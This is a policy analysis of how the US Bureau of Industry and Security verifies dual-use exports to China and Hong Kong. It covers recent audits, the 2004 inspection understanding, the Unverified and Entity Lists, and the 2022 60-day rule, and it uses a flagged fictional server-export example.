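BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May 2026 audit. It agreed to revise its written guidance, train specialists and supervisors, develop a systematic targeting method, and require supervisors to confirm that follow-up has happened before they close a check. It rejected a proposed study of the cost of better software, saying it was already introducing automated tools as money became available, and the inspector general accepted that answer. BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, and that disagreement remained unresolved.

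BIS replied to the inspector general that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks had ended in a result other than favorable, which it said showed that the checks were effective. That figure represents 132 of the 676 checks, but 94 of the 132 were unverified. Only 38, less than 6 percent of the total, were unfavorable, meaning that they had found signs of a violation. (The inspector general's summary of the reply mistakenly describes the whole 20 percent as unfavorable.) An unverified check can be valuable if it exposes a company that doesn't exist at its stated address, but only if someone acts on the result, and acting on results was BIS's weakest area.

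### Which findings apply to China

For its June 2026 audit, the inspector general examined post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Specialists had not submitted 76 of them for closure on time. Half of those had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. As a result, specialists had not opened investigative leads for five checks and had not added the Chinese parties in 13 checks to the watch list. BIS did not correct the 13 cases until the auditors pointed them out. It then added the party to the list, opened a lead or did both.

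In the May audit, BIS blamed late additions to the watch list on the workload from the Russia sanctions. The China results make that explanation less convincing, although the same few specialists may have let China cases wait while they dealt with Russia. The June audit gives a simpler cause. IMS-R can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open the records one by one to find overdue checks. BIS managers did not know about these delays until the auditors told them.

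The inspector general did not examine how BIS selects shipments to China, because the May audit had already covered selection. The May audit's findings on selection very likely apply to China as well, because specialists use the same annual guidelines and software for every country. The eight people the auditors interviewed may also have been most or all of the division, which had seven specialists in 2018, and at least one of the Russia-related checks concerned a company supposedly in Hong Kong. It is less certain whether China files have the same gaps in their supporting documents, since the June audit does not report on this.

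BIS agreed with both recommendations in the June audit but objected to the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls on China. It described the problems as the "last administration's weaknesses". The weaknesses are older than that administration, since the 2020 audit found overdue checks and inconsistent targeting in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. BIS promised to update the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement regularly on the results of post-shipment verifications. It has no plans to add automatic reminders to IMS-R because it intends to overhaul its computer systems, including IMS-R.

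## On what terms does China admit American inspectors?

MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, admits American officers on terms set mainly by an understanding the two governments reached in April 2004. The text is classified, so outsiders know only what officials, auditors and a congressional committee have disclosed about it.

### Checks before 2004

In a Commerce Department announcement from about 2000, F. Amanda DeBusk, the department's head of export enforcement, said the first agreement on the checks "took over 15 years and a number of Administrations". Most of the checks concerned high-performance computers, and the department was at the time still working with MOFCOM's predecessor to finish the remaining ones.

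*Export Controls* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined how such checks worked in practice. It found that the Commerce Department approved 26,340 licenses for dual-use exports in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Of these, 7,680 were for 14 "countries of concern", a group that included China, India, Israel and Russia. China accounted for 2,644 of them, more than any other country in the group. The department completed post-shipment verifications on 428 of the 7,680 licenses, or about 6 percent. The share for China alone may have been higher or lower.

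The auditors also compared how freely four governments let American officials in:

| Government | Access in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | Officials had to follow set protocols, and China limited the number of checks each year |
| India | India refused access to some sites and goods, but in May 2003 it opened every site the agents asked to see |
| Russia | Officials did not have to give notice and could check any type of item, though some government bodies wanted advance clearance |
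| Hong Kong | Officials did not have to give notice and could check any item |

China also seems to have restricted BIS checks to certain goods. A Chinese ministry official told GAO in September 2003 that a new arrangement, then under negotiation, would widen the range of goods BIS could check.

The checks had weaknesses besides limited access. Across the countries of concern, agents rated 62 checks favorable without seeing the goods. About three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics. China admitted technical specialists at least once, in February 2003, when the Commerce Department brought in engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department. The engineers first spent a day learning about the semiconductor tools they were going to inspect, and they concluded that the Chinese company had complied with its license.

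GAO concluded that the checks provided only limited assurance that buyers were using goods properly. The Commerce Department objected that GAO had exaggerated the role of the checks. BIS made a similar objection in its 2026 reply to the inspector general.

### What is known about the 2004 understanding

In October 2003, Kenneth Juster, the Under Secretary who headed BIS, said in a speech that the United States needed to be able to conduct "routine end-use checks in China" (FreightWaves, *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*, 2003). Six months later, he and China's vice minister of commerce exchanged letters setting out an understanding. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), the American government's summary of the talks, describes the understanding only in general terms, as a set of procedures for visits and a way for the two sides to consult about problems.

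The Commerce Department hoped that the understanding would lead to more high-technology exports to China, which would benefit both governments. Juster said in an October 2004 speech that BIS could be more flexible about licenses when a country allowed visits, but not when it refused them or made them too difficult. He told reporters that American teams were now making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). Juster was praising his own agreement after only six months, though. In an April 2006 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the two ministries still called its full implementation "essential", which suggests that some of it was not yet working.

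The best-documented term is the End-User Statement, the sealed paper that the fictional Larkfield Systems had to obtain through its importer. Under the understanding, a shipment needs this statement from MOFCOM, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). BIS, which had required the statement only for goods controlled for national security reasons, changed its own rules to support this. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) proposed requiring it for all licensed goods worth more than $5,000, which BIS expected would make checks easier to carry out. The final version of *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) raised the threshold to $50,000 for most goods.

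The End-User Statement requirement may leave a large gap in inspections. Goods that need no license generally have no statement, and neither do chips smuggled into China through a third country. If the understanding covers only shipments with a statement, BIS has no agreed procedure for visiting companies that hold such goods. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2008 that the understanding provided a framework for all export control inspections in China. But that year it was also asking some companies to obtain statements that American rules did not require so that it could visit them, which suggests that visits depended on the statements in practice.

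In December 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a critical review of BIS (*McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). According to a summary of the review by the lawyers McClafferty and Mince, *House 90-Day Review Report* (2023), BIS must check a shipment to China within 180 days but can check shipments to other countries for up to five years after shipment.

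The 180-day limit is a serious restriction. In the invented example, Huating resold 20 of its servers six months after they arrived, more than 180 days after shipment. The officer who later found them missing could not have visited unless MOFCOM allowed an exception. A dishonest buyer who knew about the limit could wait for it to pass. MOFCOM can also prevent a check without refusing it, by taking too long to offer a date.

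The committee also found that the agreement allows only one full-time Export Control Officer in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. But BIS lists two officer positions in Beijing. China may have later accepted a second officer, or one of the two may not count as full-time under the agreement.

Little is public about how much notice BIS must give or who accompanies the officer. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) that getting MOFCOM "to participate" in a check was "challenging to say the least". This suggests that ministry officials both approve visits and take part in them. It is also unclear whether China still limits the number of checks each year, as it did before 2004.

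### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has traditionally been much easier to work in, and officers could make checks there without notice. A 1992 law also required the US government to keep treating the city as separate from the mainland in trade matters, so many goods that needed a license for the mainland could go to Hong Kong without one, as the Interagency Offices of Inspector General (2007) explained in a review of export controls for China.

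These looser rules made Hong Kong an attractive transit point for goods bound for the mainland, but BIS did not always use its access there well. In March 2006, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* criticized BIS for checking goods in Hong Kong that anyone could have sent on to the mainland without a license, at the expense of goods that did need one.

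BIS arranges visits through MOFCOM on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, even though American rules now treat Hong Kong as part of China. In 2003, officers could visit Hong Kong sites without notice, but they may no longer be able to, because Beijing has since tightened its control over the city.

### The dispute over pre-approved buyers

In June 2007, BIS introduced the Validated End-User program, which allowed pre-approved companies in China to receive certain goods without a separate license for each sale. In return, the companies had to accept "on-site reviews" by American officials. GAO found in 2008 that BIS had launched the program without first agreeing with China on how to conduct the reviews.

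BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. That same month, MOFCOM announced that organizations in China could not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. The companies had therefore promised the United States access that they could not grant on their own. Two of the five were subsidiaries of American companies, so American inspectors needed Chinese permission even to review an American-owned plant. China also asked the Commerce Department not to approve any more companies until the two governments agreed on terms.

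GAO recommended that the department suspend the program until it had an agreement that specifically covered these reviews. The department disagreed, saying that it could already inspect the companies under the 2004 understanding and was negotiating an addendum only because the existing procedures were cumbersome. The program was supposed to reduce paperwork, but in April 2008 the department had asked the five companies to obtain End-User Statements voluntarily so that it could conduct reviews. Some suppliers kept using ordinary licenses to avoid the extra work.

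The Commerce Department was right that it might be able to conduct reviews in China. A senior MOFCOM official told GAO in March 2008 that the ministry would accept reviews under either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. But GAO had good reason to doubt that this was enough. The department had asked to review one company, but the two sides postponed the visit while they negotiated. The BIS officer in Beijing also told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the reviews.

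The governments settled the matter in January 2009 with another classified agreement. BIS then began the reviews, according to GAO's web page for *Export Controls* (2008). In November 2011, the governments agreed to shorten MOFCOM's review of end-user papers, according to BIS's *China High Technology Trade*.

How well the 2004 understanding worked in its early years is hard to judge because the Commerce Department did not let GAO publish the number of checks in China. The department argued that the figures would help people who wanted to break the rules, although such figures had previously been public. GAO did report that 903 licenses for sending semiconductor equipment and materials to China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, about 62 percent of the total, required BIS to carry out a post-shipment verification.

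In its 2006 review, the inspector general found five licenses for China that required a post-shipment verification, and BIS had not carried out any of the verifications. The inspector general recommended that BIS's enforcement officers monitor these license conditions, which suggests that at least some of the fault was in Washington.

### How China has held up visits

American officials have complained about several problems in mainland China. The most serious is that MOFCOM sometimes offers no date for a check. According to BIS, the ministry scheduled no checks for more than two years before October 2022, when BIS adopted the 60-day rule in response.

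After a long delay, the officer gets in, but the company has had more time to move goods or prepare its papers. BIS may also run out of time under the 180-day limit. The 2008 postponement was different because both governments had agreed to wait for the outcome of their negotiations.

China has also kept some visits short. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said in November 2022 that MOFCOM had routinely "constrained" checks while she was in government, and had sometimes given officials only half a day (Export Compliance Daily, *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings*). Half a day can be enough. BIS's Sentinel teams usually make five or six checks a day in other countries, and an officer could count Huating's 50 servers in an hour or two. The limit would be much tighter at a large chip factory, where an officer might have to follow many machines and materials through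 production.

Nikakhtar also thought that American officials would very likely leave a check in China unsure whether someone had "doctored" the books and other materials they had seen, a concern that a longer visit might not resolve.

Restricted access is a separate problem because it limits what BIS can check, however long the officer stays. Before 2004, for example, China limited the number of checks and the range of goods they could cover. These limits applied before an officer set out, so they would not show up in the results of individual visits.

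### Was the pandemic to blame?

The period without checks overlapped heavily with the coronavirus pandemic. China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept strict controls until December 2022. Cities locked down at short notice, and an officer who traveled from Beijing to Suzhou risked quarantine. Matthew Axelrod, then the Assistant Secretary for export enforcement, said in September 2024 that the mainland authorities had been more helpful since the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers*.

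But the pandemic does not explain the whole period well. BIS had an officer post in Beijing, so not every check required someone to enter the country. Travel within China was fairly normal for much of late 2020 and 2021, and MOFCOM could have arranged visits in Beijing itself. American officials had also complained about obstruction long before the pandemic.

The timing of the recovery also suggests that the pandemic doesn't fully explain the halt in checks. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said on December 6, 2022 that MOFCOM had been "more forthcoming" since the new policy two months earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*. China was only beginning to lift its pandemic restrictions then. The pandemic probably prevented many visits, especially during the lockdowns of 2022, but a complete stop for more than two years looks more like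 a choice by MOFCOM, or at least a lack of effort.

Estevez said it was "not the first time" BIS had seen such a change of attitude, and that the improvement's value would depend on how long it lasted. BIS had reason to be cautious, because the cooperation Juster praised in 2004 had given way to the dispute over pre-approved buyers three years later.

### China's case

MOFCOM has not rejected US visits in principle, but it has insisted on its right to approve them and set their terms. Its 2007 order applied to all foreign governments, and the official who met GAO the following year was willing to accept reviews on agreed terms. Requiring approval is an ordinary claim of sovereignty, and the United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect a factory in Texas just because its owner had promised them access.

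China objects more strongly to the penalties. Its ministries regularly condemn American export blacklists as unilateral and accuse Washington of stretching national security to hold back Chinese companies. The complaint has some merit for end-use checks, because BIS can penalize a company for a visit that the Chinese government prevented. But MOFCOM could spare many of these companies by scheduling visits promptly.

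China can also point to its 2004 and 2009 agreements with the United States as evidence of cooperation, and to senior American officials' praise for its conduct in 2004, 2022 and 2024. Those officials had an interest in presenting their own policies as successful, but they would also have known if China was still refusing visits. The record supports the claim that China has cooperated at times, but not that it has done so consistently.

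The original bargain has also become less attractive to Beijing. In 2004, the United States offered the prospect of more high-technology trade in return for visits. From 2019, it placed growing restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies, and in October 2022 it cut off most sales of advanced AI chips. MOFCOM may well have seen less reason to help enforce rules increasingly aimed at China's industry.

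### Access in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, BIS no longer described a general stoppage. At a hearing in February, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Assistant Secretary David Peters about delays in China. He replied that he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods, and agreed that year-long delays would not be reasonable, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026).

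This is useful but limited evidence. Peters oversaw the officers who make the checks, so he should have heard about a serious blockage. However, he did not say how long China typically takes to arrange a visit, at least in the agency's account. BIS had also just made it easier to apply for licenses to sell H200 chips to China, and reports of blocked inspections would have made that policy harder to defend.

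The June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General is more detailed but covers an earlier period. BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and the auditors found that it never carried out 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million in total. The auditors blamed poor oversight at BIS and did not mention any Chinese refusals. They recommended that supervisors make sure specialists tell officers to conduct the checks, which suggests that some of the requests may never have reached an officer, let alone MOFCOM.

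After the auditors raised the 23 cases, BIS added internal notices to its records so that the companies would face more scrutiny before receiving American goods again. By then it may have been too late for a visit in many of these cases, because if the 180-day limit applied, BIS could no longer check any mainland shipments from that period.

The audit does not rule out Chinese obstruction. BIS had some sensitive information removed from the public version, and the figures combine the mainland with Hong Kong. The small number of missed checks is hard to reconcile with a stoppage of more than two years on the mainland, unless most of the checks counted were in Hong Kong or took place after the stoppage. BIS may also have requested fewer mainland visits because it did not expect MOFCOM to schedule them.

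The public evidence up to December 2026 therefore suggests that China still admits American inspectors, but on restrictive terms. In its 2023 review, the House committee urged the Commerce Department to renegotiate those terms or impose tighter limits on exports to China. The 180-day limit would be a particular problem if Chinese companies bought large numbers of H200 chips, because BIS would need MOFCOM to schedule visits to many data centers within about six months of each shipment.

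More American staff might not solve this. Peters told the February hearing that extra money would pay for more officers overseas, but if the committee described the agreement correctly, BIS would need China's consent even to station more of them in Beijing.

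## What happens to a company on the Unverified List?

A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers face more paperwork and it usually has to promise in writing to accept American inspectors. A listing does not mean BIS found a violation. A Chinese company can end up on the list because MOFCOM never scheduled a visit, and may have trouble getting off it for the same reason.

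### Why BIS lists a company

The rules are in section 744.15 of the EAR, eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*. BIS may list a foreign party to a transaction if it can't verify the party's "bona fides", meaning its legitimacy and its reliability as a user or recipient of American goods. This has to be because BIS could not satisfactorily complete an end-use check, for reasons outside the US government's control. The section gives three examples:

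- The company can't show what happened to the goods.
- BIS can't find or contact the company, or can't confirm that it is authentic.
- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

BIS could therefore list Huating, the fictional data-center operator, if Huating said its 20 missing servers were at another site but failed to produce them. BIS could also list Huating if all 50 servers were still in the hall but MOFCOM never offered a date for a visit.

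The condition about the US government's control protects companies from being listed because of BIS's own mistakes. For example, if poor oversight explains why BIS never carried out the 23 checks it had approved in China and Hong Kong, those checks would not be grounds for listing anyone.

BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that a failed check raises doubts about a company and indicates a risk of diversion, but may not provide enough information to put the company on the Entity List. The Unverified List covers these cases. BIS publishes each company's name and address but generally not the reason its check failed, so an American supplier can't tell from the list whether a customer hid its servers or its government didn't cooperate with the check.

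### What changes for the buyer and its suppliers

BIS proposed the current restrictions in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013) and adopted them that December.

Suppliers can no longer use license exceptions for any transaction involving the listed company. A license exception is a standing permission to ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license if the sale meets set conditions. Without it, the supplier has to apply for a license and wait for an answer.

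Exporters must also file an electronic record with the government for every export of physical goods to the company, including low-value shipments that might otherwise not need one. The filings help BIS's specialists see more of what the company is buying.

If the goods need no license, the supplier must first obtain a signed statement from the listed company. A person with authority to bind the company has to sign it, and a post office box is not enough as an address. In the statement, the company:

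- declares the end use, the end user and the country where the goods will finally go
- agrees not to use, reexport or transfer the goods in ways the EAR prohibit
- agrees to cooperate with end-use checks and give full and accurate information about where the goods are
- agrees to provide copies of the statement and its other export records

One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties, as long as the supplier keeps a log of them.

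The promise to accept checks covers anything subject to the EAR in any transaction the company took part in over the previous five years, not only the goods in the current order. If BIS listed Huating, and Larkfield then sold it a replacement cable that needed no license, Huating would have to agree to checks on the servers too.

In mainland China, though, the company may be unable to keep this promise, because it may need MOFCOM's permission for a visit and the 180-day limit may have passed. Huating could sign the statement in good faith and still have to turn an officer away. The statement is more useful in Hong Kong, where BIS does not have to go through MOFCOM.

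The restrictions matter less for the most advanced AI chips. H200 servers need a license for China whether or not the buyer is on the list, and the signed statement is required only for goods that don't need a license. If Larkfield applied to sell Huating more servers after Huating was listed, the legal procedure would be much the same as before. But BIS would have publicly recorded its doubts about Huating, and would presumably be reluctant to approve the sale. The new paperwork would mostly affect cables, cooling equipment and other ordinary supplies.

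BIS usually gives shipments already on their way about a month to proceed under the old terms. When it added companies on April 25, 2025, for example, goods already in transit or on the dock could go without the new paperwork if they left before May 27.

### How it differs from the Entity List

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | BIS could not confirm the party's legitimacy through an end-use check | Specific facts point to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or to a significant risk of them |
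| Effect | No license exceptions, a signed statement for unlicensed goods, and electronic filing of physical exports | Suppliers need a license for the items specified in the entry, often everything subject to the EAR, and BIS often refuses it |
| Who decides | BIS | A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, by majority vote |
| Way off | Usually a completed check that confirms the party's legitimacy | A unanimous vote of the committee |

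Under an Unverified List entry, Larkfield could send Huating the replacement cable without a license once it had the signed statement.

The End-User Review Committee controls the Entity List. According to eCFR's *Control Policy*, the part of the EAR that contains both lists, the committee votes on a proposal within 30 days unless its members all agree to wait. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to higher bodies and finally to the President. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the Entity List unless a higher body overrules it. A company on the Unverified List has to convince only one official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement.

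A company can leave the Entity List quickly. In October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Arrow China Electronics Trading, part of the American electronics distributor Arrow. The End-User Review Committee agreed to remove it after BIS received further information, according to a November rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

BIS also extended the Entity List's restrictions, but not the Unverified List's, to companies at least half owned by listed ones in September 2025. The extension covered an estimated 20,000 additional companies in China, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in October 2025.

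### Getting off the list

To get off the Unverified List, a company writes to the director of the Office of Enforcement Analysis, giving its reasons and evidence that it is legitimate. The Deputy Assistant Secretary reviews the request and makes BIS's final decision.

To remove a company from the list, BIS normally has to complete a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification, not just review paperwork. A mainland company therefore needs MOFCOM to allow a visit, and could remain on the list even if it is willing to give BIS access to its premises and records. If the host government won't cooperate, BIS may accept another form of verification, but the regulation calls this a "limited circumstance" and does not describe what the company would have to provide.

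BIS has removed Chinese companies from the list after verifying them. It removed six in July 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*. It removed two more in April 2025, Bada Group Hong Kong Corporation and PNC Systems (Jiangsu), according to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025). Jiangsu is a mainland province, so the removal of PNC Systems suggests that MOFCOM had allowed a visit there.

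Some companies come off the Unverified List because BIS has found more serious problems. The April 2025 rule also removed Small Leopard Electronics, which BIS had put on the Entity List six months earlier. Counting every removal as a successful check would therefore overstate how many companies BIS had cleared.

Others seem likely to stay indefinitely. Twelve of the Chinese and Hong Kong entries from June 2014 were still on the list in July 2026. If a company was a shell that its owners have since abandoned, nobody is likely to ask BIS to remove it.

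### Chinese companies on the list

In mid-July 2026, the list had 102 entries under China, more than for all other countries combined. Of these, 66 had only Hong Kong addresses, 35 had only mainland addresses and one had both.

Most of the entries are in Hong Kong, where BIS has had better access. Better access lets officers visit a company's address and discover that nobody is there. Three companies on the list have used Room 19C of the Lockhart Centre as an address: Boqur International (listed in 2016), Swelatel Technology (2019) and Emax Technology (2020). Haberstock, the former officer in Hong Kong, described shared addresses as a warning sign. They don't prove that the companies have the same owner, since unrelated firms can use the same address service.

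Many of the mainland entries, by contrast, are organizations that an officer could easily find. They include two large aircraft makers, Changhe Aircraft Industries Group and Jiangxi Hongdu Aviation, which BIS listed in 2018, and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, which has been on the list since 2020. BIS presumably listed them because it could not get in or could not account for the goods.

The table shows several of the larger sets of additions since 2020. It leaves out October 2022 to December 2023, when BIS was using the list as part of the 60-day rule.

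| Date | Added worldwide | Added in mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 26 | 6 |
| February 2022 | 33 | 33 |
| July 2024 | 13 | 8 |
| October 2024 | 8 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 18 | 5 |

A listing can do more commercial damage than its legal terms suggest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* summarizes the additions of February 2022. One of the companies added was Wuxi Biologics, which makes drugs for other pharmaceutical firms. Its Hong Kong shares fell by more than a fifth on the news, although it could still import American goods. Investors may have feared that suppliers would avoid the company or that harsher restrictions would follow. BIS verified its Wuxi operation and removed it from the list that October.

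One large company's share price is weak evidence of how listing affects the others. A small Hong Kong trader has no share price and may be able to start again under a new name. For an established manufacturer, the main harm may be that American suppliers decide a modest order is not worth the extra paperwork and risk. By July 2026, only four of the 33 entries from February 2022 were still on the list.

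All five companies that BIS added under China in April 2025 had only Hong Kong addresses. Six more were in Finland, several of them in towns near the Russian border, which suggests that BIS was more concerned with goods going to Russia than with mainland China.

BIS issued three rules updating the Unverified List in the ten months to April 2025, but from then until mid-July 2026 it did not add or remove anyone. Additions to the Entity List also paused. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added to that list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but not at all between October 2025 and June 26, 2026. They connect that pause with the Busan summit, after which the Commerce Department held back export control actions affecting China. The truce could help explain why the Unverified List stayed unchanged, but not why the updates stopped, because the last one came six months before the summit.

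An interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but the administration held off during the pause to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The committee's vote may therefore decide whether a firm is listed under the regulations but not in practice. This also weakens the Unverified List, since a company has less to fear from being on it if the government isn't adding names to the harsher list.

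### Failed checks that did not lead to a listing

Most companies that BIS fails to verify probably never appear on the list. In its May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared unverified ratings with additions to the list:

| Fiscal year | Unverified checks | Led to a listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 0 |
| 2023 | 65 | 8 |

BIS listed the company in 8 of the 94 cases, or about 9 percent. Nominating a company is a judgment call, so the other 86 cases were not all mistakes. Some of the companies may have had a reasonable explanation, and BIS could have decided to pursue others through an investigation or the Entity List. But specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the company in 19 of those 86 cases. If BIS had listed those too, the share would have been about 29 percent.

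One check concerned a company that was supposed to be based in Hong Kong and to be the ultimate consignee of a shipment. It did not respond to BIS's request for a visit and, according to the trip report, had no location in the city. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, and the regulation gives a company that BIS can't locate or contact as an example of when to do so. But nobody nominated the company, which BIS supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

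The internal watch list is only a partial substitute, because exporters can't see it. An American supplier of parts that don't need a license could have checked the Unverified List, not found the Hong Kong company, and shipped to it without asking for a signed statement.

The audit did not cover mainland checks in general, so the 9 percent figure can't be applied to them. BIS listed mainland companies in large numbers in February 2022, in the same fiscal year that none of the 29 Russia-related cases led to a listing. A genuine mainland manufacturer could therefore face public restrictions because its government had not arranged a visit, while a Hong Kong consignee that an officer could not find faced none.

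## Did the 60-day rule make China allow more checks?

The 60-day rule probably did make China allow more checks, at least in its first few months. BIS introduced it on October 7, 2022, after what it described as more than two years without a scheduled check in mainland China. If BIS asks to check a company and can't do so within 60 days, it begins adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it begins moving the company to the Entity List. Visits increased within weeks. The rule's effect is harder to judge after China lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. By mid-2026, BIS had gone months without adding anyone to either list.

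### The memorandum and the new regulation

BIS issued two documents on October 7, the same day it announced its main controls on AI chips for China. One was a memorandum from Assistant Secretary Matthew Axelrod to his enforcement staff, titled *Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks*. It set the two 60-day periods. The other amended section 744.11 of the EAR, which sets the grounds for putting a company on the Entity List.

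Section 744.11 already let the government list a company that had itself blocked a check, for example by refusing entry, giving false information or stalling. The amendment also lets it list a company on the Unverified List because of a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" in arranging a check, even if the company's own conduct had no link to the failure. Under another new sentence, a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control".

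The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the notice announcing the amendment that it is less able to prevent diversion or resolve its doubts about a buyer if it can't make timely checks. It therefore considers a government's deliberate and sustained obstruction contrary to American interests, and it said that a company it can't check may be at significant risk of becoming involved in harmful activities.

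The amendment gave the government the legal power to list these companies but set no deadlines. The memorandum specified when BIS staff should start the process.

### How the two periods work

Suppose BIS asks MOFCOM on March 1 for a visit to Huating, the fictional data-center operator in Suzhou, and MOFCOM never offers a date. The process could go like this:

| Date | Event | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
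| March 1 | BIS requests the check | BIS |
| April 30 | The first 60 days end, and BIS starts the process of listing Huating | BIS |
| May 15 | Huating goes on the Unverified List, and the second period begins | BIS |
| July 14 | The second 60 days end, and BIS proposes Huating for the Entity List | BIS |
| August 13 | The End-User Review Committee votes, unless its members all agree to wait | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, by majority |

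Neither listing is automatic. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, a November 2022 speech to exporters, Axelrod (2022) promised only that BIS would "initiate the regulatory process" at the end of each period. The interagency committee can vote against the Entity List proposal. Under the amendment, committee members are to judge whether reviewing Huating's purchases in advance would help BIS prevent violations.

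The second period starts when BIS lists the company, not when the first period ends. In the example, the paperwork took 15 days. The policy as Axelrod described it sets no time limit on this step, so a slow or reluctant BIS can delay the whole process by not publishing the first listing.

Axelrod also said that BIS stops processing the company's license applications until it completes a successful check, and that it requires a pre-license check for every later application. These restrictions may matter more to buyers of AI chips than the Unverified List's paperwork. H200 chips need a license for China anyway, so Huating could not buy any more of them while the dispute lasted.

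The two periods can run past the 180-day limit on checks in mainland China. If Larkfield's servers left Texas on January 1, BIS would have until June 30 to visit them, but the second period would end two weeks later. MOFCOM could argue that a visit after June 30 was too late. BIS might still clear Huating by checking a later shipment or a pending application, but it could no longer insist on seeing the servers that had prompted the request.

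Huating might not know that the first period had begun, because BIS sends its request to MOFCOM. *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the policy does not explain how companies will learn that they were listed because of their government's conduct. The firm advised American exporters to ask their business partners about requests for checks, since a customer could go from unlisted to the Entity List in a little over four months.

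### The first companies

On October 7, BIS added 31 organizations, all in China, to the Unverified List. They included ShanghaiTech University, the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). YMTC is state-owned, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini described it as China's largest maker of NAND flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. BIS also started the second 60-day period immediately for companies already on the list.

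BIS did not publish which of the 31 had missed a check because of MOFCOM, so Edwards (2022) concluded in *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments* that it was unclear whether the second period applied to the 31. Axelrod largely settled this in his speech when he said that all 31, along with 50 companies listed earlier, could move to the Entity List as soon as December 6.

BIS announced the results on December 15:

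| Group | Number | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese parties | 26 | Left the Unverified List | BIS had verified them |
| Pakistani party | 1 | Left the Unverified List | BIS had verified it |
| Russian parties | 9 | Moved to the Entity List | Russia had prevented timely checks |
| YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment | 2 | Moved to the Entity List | Reasons unrelated to the prevention of a check |

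The first three rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The last row comes from the bureau's press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

The groups overlap, because one of the two companies in the last row seems to have passed its check. BIS had verified 26 Chinese parties, but according to the press release, only 25 left the restricted lists altogether. A companion rule in the Federal Register (2022) took one more company off the Unverified List because it was going onto the Entity List. The other company in the last row must therefore have been among the 26, though the press release does not identify it.

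A successful check therefore did not protect a company from the Entity List. YMTC also faced pressure from Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, who had lobbied BIS for years to list it, citing extensive links with the Chinese government and military.

BIS carried out its threat against the Russian companies only ten days after the December 6 deadline. Their suppliers now needed a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications under a policy of denial. But this was an easy case because the United States had already imposed severe export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine that February, so it had little trade or cooperation left to lose.

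No Chinese company moved to the Entity List in December because of a blocked check. The December rules dealt with 37 parties on the Unverified List, so at least 44 of the 81 that Axelrod had described as at risk were still on that list after the deadline. BIS may already have checked some of them or had visits scheduled. It may also have chosen not to punish China for the remaining delays while MOFCOM was arranging visits.

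### Further listings and removals in 2023

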